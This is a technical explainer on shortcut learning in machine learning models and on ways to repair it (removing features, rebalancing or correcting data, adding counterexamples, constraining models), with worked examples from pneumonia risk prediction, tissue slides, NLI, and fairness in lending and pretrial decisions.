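# Repairing a shortcut in a trained model: removing the feature, correcting the data, adding counterexamples and constraining the model

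## What a shortcut is and what a repair has to achieve

A shortcut is a model's reliance on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a sound basis for the decision once the model is in use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects typical cases, including an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on markers that differed from hospital to hospital. The problem is also studied under other names, including spurious correlation, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *The Clever Hans Mirage*).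 Repairing a shortcut means changing the data, the inputs or the model so that the prediction rests on a sounder basis.

### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived). A less accurate system that learned readable if-then rules produced the strange rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

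The rule was true of the data. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the pattern was unsound for the planned use. The model was meant to give advice before admission, and if it scored asthmatics as low-risk, it would recommend sending them home without the treatment that had kept earlier asthmatic patients alive.

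The networks had learned from the same kind of records, so the project assumed that they had picked up the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues name three ways to repair such a network: retrain it without the asthmatic patients, remove the asthma feature, or relabel the asthmatics as deaths. Retraining without the asthmatics leaves the network with no evidence about them. If only the asthma feature is removed, the network is still trained on their good outcomes and can link those outcomes to other signs of asthma, such as wheezing, which the records also listed. Relabelling, as Caruana and colleagues concede, confounds care with death.

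The project could have corrected the asthma pattern in the networks, but it rejected them because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and no one would have noticed. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but held it in a single visible weight, which a person could set to zero or make positive.

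The worry seems to have been justified. Some twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model to the records of 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets. Such a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, and a physician can inspect and redraw the curves. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original study had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, though they had not confirmed it. If the project had corrected its network for asthma and put it into use, the network would probably still have contained the other two patterns.

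### Terms and measures

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, so statistics alone cannot settle it, and even a perfect correlation can be spurious. In the paper's example, a model sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The background is spurious if the task is to identify the kind of bird, but relevant if the task is to identify where the bird lives.

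The *shortcut feature* is the one the model relies on, such as asthma, a watermark or the colour of a slide. A *core feature* is a sound basis for the decision, and the model should base its prediction on it. A *proxy* is another input that correlates with the shortcut feature, as wheezing presumably does with asthma, so the model can still use the shortcut after someone deletes the shortcut feature itself. A *group* consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut feature, following the convention in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019).

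A small example makes the measures concrete. Its proportions come from Delzer and Bender, who wanted conditions like those in medicine, where data are scarce and the shortcut is strong. There are 800 training images of tissue under a microscope, half of them healthy and half with breast cancer metastases. They come from two hospitals, and the equipment gives one hospital's images a pink cast and the other's a purple one. Suppose the pink hospital mainly does preventive screening and the purple one mainly treats cancer. Colour then goes with the diagnosis almost everywhere:

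| Group | Training images | Accuracy of a model that uses only colour |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, pink | 392 | 100% |
| Healthy, purple | 8 | 0% |
| Cancer, pink | 8 | 0% |
| Cancer, purple | 392 | 100% |

The correlation between colour and label is (392 × 392 − 8 × 8) / (400 × 400) = 0.96. The two groups of eight are the *minority groups*, in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

*Average accuracy* is the share of all images that the model gets right. For the colour-only model that is 784 out of 800, or 98%. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, here 0%. Delzer and Bender also take the plain mean of the four group accuracies, which is 50%, no better than guessing.

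*Robust accuracy* is a stricter measure that counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly for every value of the shortcut feature, so the model would have to classify each slide correctly in both pink and purple. The colour-only model scores 0%. Khani and Liang (2020) define the corresponding robust error in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. It is the average over examples of max ℓ(y, M(z, s′)), where z is an example's core features, y is its label, M is the model, ℓ is the loss, and the maximum is over all values s′ that the shortcut feature can take.

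A model can have low worst-group accuracy without relying on a shortcut. For example, a model that ignores colour may still miss many of the pink hospital's cancers because they are smaller and harder to see. Its worst-group accuracy is low, but recolouring a slide never changes its answer, so its robust accuracy equals its average accuracy. A gap between average and robust accuracy is much more direct evidence that a model relies on the feature. However, measuring robust accuracy requires producing the same slide in the other colour with nothing else altered, and for many features such a change is hard to make.

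An ordinary held-out test is of little use because it usually comes from the same source as the training data and carries the same correlation. The colour-only model would score about 98% on it too. Splitting the score by group helps only if the groups are large enough. Delzer and Bender's validation set has 200 images, with two in each minority group, so accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and random guessing would reach 100% a quarter of the time. For their final scores they used much larger test sets (1,700 images per group for the tissue slides), which someone repairing a real model with 1,000 images in total will not have.

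### Why training favours shortcuts

Standard training minimises the average loss over the training examples. That loss doesn't depend on whether the model reaches a right answer through colour or through the tissue, and colour gives the right answer in 784 of 800 cases, so relying on it lowers the loss. The shortcut is also usually simpler than the core feature, and simplicity alone can be enough for a model to learn it.

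*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues that isolates that factor. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough for a perfect score. The networks used only the digit, and swapping the vehicle for something else did not change their predictions. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles all failed to make the networks use the vehicle.

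Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression, which lets them measure both a feature's simplicity and its predictive value in bits. A model that relies on a given feature takes L + N × D bits. L is the length of the model's description, which they estimate from how quickly a network learns the feature. N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. A shortcut has a smaller L and a larger D than the core feature. A learner that minimizes this total therefore relies on the core feature only when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D.

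In the tissue example, the 16 counterexamples only weakly favour a model that uses tissue over one that uses colour. A colour-only predictor that is right 98% of the time leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty per label, or about 113 bits over 800 images. If the tissue fully determines the diagnosis, a model that uses tissue is worth learning, on this account, only if its description is at most 113 bits longer than that of a model that uses colour. Ten times as many images in the same proportions would raise this limit to about 1,130 bits.

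Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits, varying how simple and how predictive each feature was. The theory predicted the dataset sizes at which networks would switch between features, and these predictions correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks did switch, although the switch was gradual and the theory predicts an abrupt one. More data did not always help. In a second set-up, the images also carried intricate watermarks that revealed the label, and with enough data the networks switched from the digit, which they had used at intermediate dataset sizes, to the watermarks.

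A model can rely on a shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this with a linear model in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They generated 1,000 training points with 300 inputs each. One input, the core feature, equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the remaining 298 were noise. The model, trained with the usual log-loss, classified every training point correctly but scored below 40% on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

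Gradient descent with log-loss drifts towards the solution that separates the classes with the smallest weights, out of all those that classify every training point correctly. The shortcut is a large input, so a small weight on it gives a comfortable margin on nine tenths of the points. The model fits the remaining tenth through noise peculiar to those points. This takes only small weights when there are many inputs, because memorising a point adds to its own margin in proportion to the number of inputs, while the disturbance to the other points grows only with the square root of that number. Using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions therefore takes smaller weights than relying on the intended feature.

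Large networks show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on 4,795 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, only 56 of which showed a waterbird on land. The network classified every training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. On a celebrity-face dataset, where the task was to identify hair colour and the shortcut feature was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Training accuracy in the minority groups is therefore almost worthless as evidence that a repair has worked, because a network that classifies all 16 of the awkward tissue slides correctly may have memorised them.

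### The remedies and what to ask of them

The most obvious repair is to remove the shortcut feature from the inputs, for instance by converting the slides to greyscale. If the feature cannot be removed cleanly, concept erasure changes the model's internal representation so that a given class of predictors can no longer recover colour from it. Correcting the data and its balance means fixing wrong or misleading labels, giving the 16 minority images more weight, or refitting the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Adding counterexamples means collecting or generating more images in which colour points to the wrong diagnosis. Constraining the model means leaving the data unchanged and limiting what the model can learn, for example by penalising it when its output responds to colour, or by requiring that asthma never lower a predicted risk.

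For each of them, it matters how much accuracy the repair loses and for whom. Suppose a repaired tissue model is 90% accurate in all four groups. On patients like those in the training set, average accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, so errors rise from 16 to 80 per 800 images. The majority groups bear all of this loss, while the minority groups gain, including the cancer patients at the screening hospital, all of whom the colour-only model had missed. The repaired model is also more accurate on average wherever the minority groups make up more than a tenth of the cases. There is a real argument for leaving the shortcut in if we know that the mix of patients will never change and we count all errors equally, but neither condition is easy to meet in medicine.

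What a repair entitles one to claim matters just as much. Deleting the asthma column guarantees that the column has no effect on the prediction, but not that asthmatics get a sensible score, since a proxy may carry the old pattern. It also doesn't address any similar problem with chest pain. A high worst-group accuracy supports a claim only about the groups that somebody thought to define, on data like the test data. The pneumonia project needed assurance about patterns that nobody had thought of, which none of the three repairs to its network could have supplied.

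## Finding the cause of the shortcut and deciding what the model should do instead

In the pneumonia records, the treatment caused the problem, not the asthma column itself. So before choosing a remedy, it helps to find out how the shortcut feature came to predict the label, what effect it should have on the prediction, and whether the model relies on it.

### Four origins

Steinmann and colleagues separate correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. To choose a repair, we need a slightly finer division into four origins. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "influences".

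An artifact of recording is a mark that equipment or processing leaves on an example. In the diagram for the tissue slides, the hospital affects the colour, and it also affects the type of patient, which in turn affects the diagnosis. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. An artifact has no part in the task, which favours removing it from the input. Balancing the data so that the mark is no longer associated with either label can also work well. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) replaced the top of each handwritten digit with red or blue noise whose colour mostly matched the label. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0%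 to 83.6%, and they could no longer recover the noise colour from the network's internal representation.

Biased selection creates a correlation by leaving cases out. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset that contains only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do. Genre and quality both affect whether a film is included (genre → inclusion in the data ← quality), so genre predicts the score in this dataset even if horror films in general are no better than comedies. The natural remedy is to bring back the missing cases. Reweighting helps if the dataset contains a few bad horror films; otherwise, someone has to collect them.

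Sometimes another process has altered the label or the outcome. In the pneumonia example, the diagram is asthma → intensive care → survival. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less accurately in some languages. The diagram there is language of the report → labelling errors → label. This favours correcting the labels, because reweighting the data would leave them wrong. The asthma patients' outcomes can't be corrected in the same way, because nobody knows which patients would have died without intensive care, so constraining the model is the better option.

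Jones and Glocker also tested how faulty labels affect accuracy. They marked 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy, in each of eleven combinations of medical image dataset and patient attribute. Where a classifier could not easily tell the group from the image (AUC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly, apparently because the network learned one rule for everybody and the other group's labels were correct. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more when the group was easier to tell from the image, as it is with chest X-rays. Hiding the group from the model might therefore help with this kind of labelling error, provided that some other group has good labels.

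The remaining cause is a real relationship that will not hold in use. Waterbirds live near water, so a bird's species affects its habitat, which affects the background of the photo. The data are correct, and the model fails only when a bird appears outside its usual habitat, such as a duck in a car park. Balancing the data, adding counterexamples and penalising the model's response to the background all suit this case. If the relationship will persist, leaving the model unchanged is also suitable. Jones and Glocker prove, for an idealised model with unlimited data, that if the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data, removing group information the model would otherwise have used always discards something useful for prediction.

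The direction of causation between input and label also matters. A bird's species determines how it looks, whereas the text of a product review influences whether readers vote it helpful. When Schrouff and colleagues added an artificial cue to Amazon reviews and then balanced the data, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 39.9%. However, accuracy on the training distribution was 57.4%, compared with 65.8% for a model trained with the cue's correlation intact.

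The loss can arise when the cue and writing quality are unrelated overall but both go with helpfulness. Helpful reviews without the cue then tend to be especially well written. Balancing changes the number of reviews of each kind but not how well written each kind is, so the cue and quality become related in the balanced data. A penalty that makes predictions independent of the cue then also removes information about quality. For such tasks, Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the penalty without balancing.

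The data alone cannot show which origin the shortcut has because, as Jones and Glocker point out, one can always construct opposing causal models that fit the same dataset equally well. The answer has to come from people who know who ordered the scans, which cases dropped out and who wrote the labels.

A failed repair can also help identify the cause. Schrouff and colleagues balanced the celebrity-face dataset, where models use gender as a shortcut to predict hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.4% to 67.4%, still far below the average accuracy of 83.9%. Pretraining the network on a large image collection helped only a little, so a poor internal representation was probably not the main problem. They then trained on the original data with a penalty on gender information. They had predicted that worst-group accuracy would level off if hair and gender were entangled in the image, and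 drop sharply if there was another confounder. It dropped to 14.6%, which suggests a second shortcut, though the figure varied widely between runs and no single other attribute stood out in the balanced data.

### Choosing the target

Once the origin is known, someone must still decide what the model should do with the feature. There are three main options, and asthma illustrates them all:

- **No effect.** Two patients who differ only in asthma get the same score.
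- **A known direction of effect.** Asthma may raise the predicted risk or leave it alone, but never lower it.
- **The true causal effect.** Asthma raises the score by as much as it would raise the risk of death under ordinary care.

The feature's causal effect is the most useful target and the hardest to estimate. It can't be estimated from the pneumonia records because so few asthmatics received ordinary care. Specifying the direction of that effect requires only medical knowledge. "No effect" is the easiest target to state and test. Veitch and colleagues write it as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the input as it would have been if the feature had had the value z. But if asthma is dangerous, a model that meets this condition still underestimates the risk to asthmatic patients.

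A repair should not aim to eliminate the effect of a feature that is partly legitimate. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, discuss negation words in natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the examples often produced a contradiction by negating the premise, so "not" became a shortcut. But the model still needs the word to interpret a hypothesis such as "the differential will not grow", which contradicts a premise about growth only because it contains "not".

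Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to distinguish the two kinds of feature. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, in examples that have both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. Negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so the model should use it, but only together with the rest of the sentence.

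A flip test on negation would therefore mark correct behaviour as failure. The alternative is to keep the cue and vary the label, but then other things in the sentence vary too. Joshi and colleagues tried this with word overlap, another cue of the same kind. For pairs with high overlap but no entailment, the language model RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% on those from its usual benchmark and 56.2% on those from HANS, a purpose-built test set with unfamiliar grammar. Part of that gap is presumably due to the grammar rather than the shortcut.

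*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) applies a similar distinction to images. It calls a feature task-relevant if changing that feature alone can change the true label. Any other feature is spurious if changing it shifts the model's score by more than a set threshold. In the paper's example, a glasses detector is allowed to respond to glasses but not to eyebrows or sunlight.

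Experts can disagree about what a model should do even when they agree about the data. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) considers a chest X-ray dataset in which more men than women have the disease. The cause may be physiology, the make-up of the sample, or a history of unequal healthcare. A clinician who thinks the cause is physiological has reason to let the model use sex, but one who suspects that doctors have been missing the disease in women does not. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) argues that when the difference is legitimate, developers should sometimes encourage a model to use such information. It also warns that a disease need not be equally predictable in every group, so a gap in accuracy is weak evidence of bias by itself. Whoever decides what the model should do should record the decision before the repair starts, because it determines what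 the final test must measure.

### Testing whether the model relies on the feature

A correlation in the data does not prove that a given model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) screens text classifiers by counting how often the model predicts the label associated with a cue when the cue is present but the true label contradicts it. It then compares this rate with the rate when the cue is absent.

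Suppose the cue is a negation word and its label is "contradiction". Among examples that are not contradictions, the model classifies 60 of the 200 with a negation as contradictions (30%), and 100 of the 1,000 without one (10%). If the cue made no difference, both groups would share the pooled rate of 160/1,200 = 0.133. The standard error of the difference would be √(0.133 × 0.867 × (1/200 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0263, so z = (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.0263, or about 7.6. UNMASK requires p < 0.01, which means a z above about 2.33 in a one-sided test, so this cue passes easily.

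The screen takes little compute, but the sentences with negations may also differ in other ways that make them look like contradictions, so Ravuru and Srivastava follow it with edits. One language model rewrites an example to remove the cue without changing the true label. A program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model labels the result without seeing the original label. They consider a cue confirmed if the edits lower the predicted probability of its label by more than 3 percentage points on average, again at p < 0.01.

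They applied the procedure to two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks:

| Task | Model | Cues that passed the screen | Cues confirmed by edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference (MNLI) | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Language inference (MNLI) | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 8 | 0 |

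The film reviews show that the screen can mislead. The cues were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and removing them while preserving the sentiment changed the prediction by only 0.67 points on average, probably because a long review contains many other signs of the writer's opinion. A repair aimed at these cues could have done harm. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased them from BERT's internal representation, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%, though refitting the last layer on balanced groups lowered it by only 0.2 points.

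The edits can also miss a shortcut. They did not confirm the MNLI cue most strongly associated with its label (a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis) on either model, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model relies on the cue. That is true in general, but this cue is poor evidence for it, because they had only 27 distinct edited examples and the average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the cues they did confirm. The evidence that the two models differ is stronger. Three cues that moved BERT's predictions had no significant effect on RoBERTa's, so a shortcut found in one model may not exist in another trained on the same data.

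On toxic comments, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points. The edits often removed other cues at the same time, so this figure is an upper limit on what these words contribute alone. The procedure shows that the model relies on these words, but whether that is a shortcut depends on what the model is meant to predict, and an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic.

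### Getting group labels and setting test data aside

Many repairs, and any measurement of worst-group accuracy, need group labels. The most direct source is manual annotation, but *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that it takes expert knowledge and much labour, and that it misses subtle cues such as particular pixels. Using metadata such as the hospital, the scanner or a film's genre takes much less work, if someone recorded it. For text, a rule can assign the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava write each cue as a line of code that is true or false of an example, so the same line also labels the groups, but such rules cannot express a topic or a style.

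For images without useful metadata, one can cluster explanations of the model's decisions. Delzer and Bender use Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which works as follows:

1. For each image, divide the model's output score among the pixels by working backwards through the layers, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. The result is a heatmap of what mattered.
2. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between more similar ones.
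3. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, and cluster the heatmaps by them.
4. Inspect each cluster, decide which feature the model was using there, and label all its images accordingly.

On photographs of horses, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* found four clusters this way. The network used the horse and rider in one cluster, hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and a source tag in the other two, one of portrait images and one of landscape images. A tag is an easy case because it sits in one place. A colour cast covers the whole slide and overlaps with the tissue, so heatmaps from deeper layers may separate the images better. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performs poorly on complex features and under severe imbalance, and its labelling errors carry over into any repair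 that uses the labels.

Other methods infer the groups from the model's mistakes, from clusters in its internal representation, or from a small labelled sample. As *ShortcutProbe* points out, these methods still need group labels on the validation data to specify which bias to address, so some hand labelling is hard to avoid.

The test data should be set aside before this work begins, because choosing cues, naming clusters and tuning a repair all fit the result to the examples used. With only 16 minority slides, setting half aside leaves just four per minority group for the repair, but slides that the network may have memorised cannot be used to test it. Ravuru and Srivastava kept their edited examples out of training for a similar reason, and could later use them to measure how strongly the repaired models still responded to each cue. They also relied mainly on HANS and gave little weight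 to worst-group accuracy on MNLI, because the MNLI groups were defined by negation, which their repairs had targeted.

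## Removing the feature from the inputs

A developer can remove a shortcut feature from the inputs by dropping a column from a table, masking part of an image or converting it to greyscale, or replacing words in a text with a neutral token. Khani and Liang, for example, replaced 17 identity terms, including "gay" and "Chinese", with a single token before training a classifier of toxic comments. The developer has to make the same change to every example, in training and in use. Masking only the images that contain a watermark would leave a blank patch that predicts the label just as well as the watermark did.

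Removing an input, as with the asthma column, guarantees that the output cannot respond to it on any data, but proxies can still carry the shortcut. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of gender, which can be revealed by names on a résumé or by browsing histories in combination. Greyscale removes the colour cast from the tissue slides, but the two hospitals' scanners may also differ in sharpness or contrast.

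Removing the feature can also reduce accuracy. The core features may be too noisy to predict the label on their own, or the removal may damage them, for example when a mask covers part of the tissue. Khani and Liang show that accuracy can fall even when neither is the case.

### When removal raises the error

Their analysis uses a noiseless linear model. Each example has d core features, z, which determine the target exactly: y = θ·z, where θ is the list of true weights. The shortcut feature is another fixed combination of the core features, s = β·z, so it adds no information about y. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the *minimum-norm solution*, the set with the smallest sum of squares, because gradient descent tends towards it.

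The smallest example has two core features with true weights [2, 2], so y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The shortcut feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. The only training example has z = [1, 0], so s = 1 and y = 2, and it contains no information about the weight of z₂ because z₂ is 0.

1. Without s, the weight on z₁ must be 2 to fit the example. The smallest solution is [2, 0], with a sum of squares of 4.
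2. With s, the weights on z₁ and s must add up to 2. Giving each a weight of 1 brings the sum of squares down to 2, so training prefers this solution.
3. On a new example, the model with s predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. It has in effect given z₂ a weight of α, although z₂ never varied in training.
4. The true weight on z₂ is 2. The model without s is off by 2 and the model with s is off by |α − 2|, so removing s raises the error whenever α lies between 0 and 4.

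For a new example with z = [1, 1], the right answer is 4. If α is 1.5, the model with s predicts 3.5 and the model without it predicts 2, so removing s makes the prediction worse. If α is −1, the model with s predicts 1 and the model without it still predicts 2, so removing s helps.

The shortcut feature thus affects how the model extrapolates to whatever the training data do not cover, which may improve predictions for some people and worsen them for others. Khani and Liang add a third core feature, z₃, again with a true weight of 2, and set s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The model with s gives z₂ its true weight of 2 and z₃ a weight of −2, while the model without s gives both a weight of 0. Removing s therefore hurts groups whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps groups whose members differ mainly in z₃.

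In general, the weight on the shortcut feature is w = (θ·Πβ) / (1 + β·Πβ), where Π keeps only the directions in which the training data vary. In the two-feature example, this is (2 × 1) / (1 + 1 × 1) = 1. Removing the feature raises the error if s and y are related in the same way in the directions the training data miss as in the directions they cover, provided w is not too large. How much each missing direction counts depends on how much the test group varies along it. A developer can't check this condition from the training data, because it depends on directions those data don't cover.

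Even when the data are balanced, removing the shortcut s can raise or lower the error. Khani and Liang fix a list of shortcut values and a list of targets, which may be statistically independent, and construct one training set and two test sets that all share these lists and differ only in their core features. Removing s raises the error on one test set and lowers it on the other. This works for any pair of lists unless the targets are a constant multiple of the shortcut values, in which case removal never helps.

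Removing one shortcut feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose there are two shortcut features, s₁ and s₂, and both equal 1 in the single training example. The weights on z₁, s₁ and s₂ must add up to 2, so each is 2/3. Removing s₂ raises the other two weights to 1 each, so the model responds 50% more strongly to s₁. Deleting asthma from the pneumonia data might likewise have made a network rely more on chronic lung disease.

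### Who gains and who loses

Khani and Liang then trained small neural networks on two image datasets, with 1,000 labelled examples each. Double-MNIST puts two handwritten digits side by side. The task was to name the first digit, and the shortcut feature was the label of the second, which matched the first digit 90% of the time. In the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, the task was to tell whether a person wears lipstick, and the shortcut feature was whether the person wears earrings. In both cases the network received the shortcut feature as a separate input beside the image. Removing the feature meant deleting only that input, so the second digit and the earrings remained visible in the images.

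| Group | Share of data | Accuracy with the feature | Without it | Without it, plus self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Double-MNIST, all** | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Digits match | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Digits differ | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| **CelebA, all** | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
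| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Overall accuracy on CelebA changed little because gains in the two minority groups offset most of the losses in the two majority groups. Per 10,000 photographs, removing the feature led to about 249 more correct answers in the minority groups and about 349 fewer in the majority groups. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from having so few labelled examples, since on Double-MNIST the difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew.

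With the feature present, robust accuracy was only 47.3% on Double-MNIST and 66.7% on CelebA. After removal it equalled ordinary accuracy, but only because robust accuracy here is measured by changing the separate input and leaving the image alone. It doesn't measure what would happen if someone edited the earrings out of a photograph.

Another CelebA experiment supports the prediction about multiple shortcuts, though the effect is modest. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a model that used both hair colour and earrings, robust accuracy with respect to earrings fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

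On toxic comments, replacing the identity terms lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Khani and Liang also measured accuracy separately on the toxic and the non-toxic comments containing each term. Among toxic comments, the gap between the terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points, and among non-toxic comments from 20.5 to 1.8. The changes were largest for "gay", where accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Some of that fall may not be a real loss, because annotators had labelled comments such as "username is gay" as toxic, and a model that stops treating the word as an insult is marked wrong on them. But other comments are toxic about one group and harmless about another, and replacing the term with a neutral token removes the information needed to tell them apart.

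Khani and Liang's remedy for the lost accuracy is *robust self-training*. The model that uses the shortcut feature first labels a large set of unlabelled examples (50,000 in the image experiments). A second model, which never receives the feature, then trains on both the original labels and the new ones. In the linear setting, with enough unlabelled data, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. In the two-feature example, its weights would be [2, α].

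This is a strange way to repair a model, because the second model copies the first one's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. In the experiments the copying was incomplete, which helped on CelebA, where self-training recovered 0.7 of the lost percentage point and kept nearly all of the gain for people wearing only earrings. On Double-MNIST it recovered the full 0.6 points but lost 7.4 of the 10.7 points the minority group had gained. On toxic comments it brought overall accuracy to 89.6%. Self-training is suitable if the feature will be missing or unreliable in use. If the aim is to help the minority groups, one should check their accuracy before adopting it.

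### How the shortcut moves to the proxies

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give a simple example of a shortcut that persists after its feature is removed. Some loan clerks set interest rates by salary and, illegitimately, by race. They don't use zip code, but it has a correlation of r with race. A linear model trained on the clerks' decisions with race included gives zip code no weight. If race is dropped, zip code receives a weight proportional to r. The model then discriminates by neighbourhood, as in redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

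A standard statistical formula gives the size of the shift. If the outcome depends on a proxy with weight b and on the shortcut feature with weight c, dropping the shortcut feature changes the proxy's weight to b + c × a, where a is the slope when predicting the shortcut feature from the proxy. The proxy's weight stays the same only if the shortcut feature has no predictive value beyond the other inputs (c = 0) or the proxy is unrelated to it (a = 0).

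*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) works through a hypothetical case with 50 Black and 50 white defendants, where a model predicts who will fail to appear in court. Forty of the Black defendants and 15 of the white defendants have a criminal record. With race included, a record adds 0.541 to the predicted probability and being Black adds 0.330. The proportion of defendants who are Black is 40/55 among those with a record and 10/45 among those without, a difference of 0.505. Dropping race should therefore raise the weight on a record by 0.330 × 0.505, or about 0.166, and it does rise from 0.541 to 0.707. The added weight comes from the correlation between having a record and being Black, but it applies to everyone with a record, including white defendants.

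Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, conclude that removing a feature can make a biased model harder to repair. The bias is usually in the labels, and deleting an input doesn't change them. When race is removed, the bias spreads in a complicated way over the many inputs that correlate with race in large real datasets, which makes it harder to detect and correct than if race had been kept. Removal would stop the model from learning the bias if race were uncorrelated with every other input and combination of inputs. Tan and colleagues say that the main benefit of exclusion is that it lets an organisation claim, incorrectly, that its model is unbiased.

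This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the formula and evidence from New York both support it. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examines a machine-learning model for pretrial release that was trained without race or ethnicity. The model recommended releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The difference must therefore have come from the model's other inputs.

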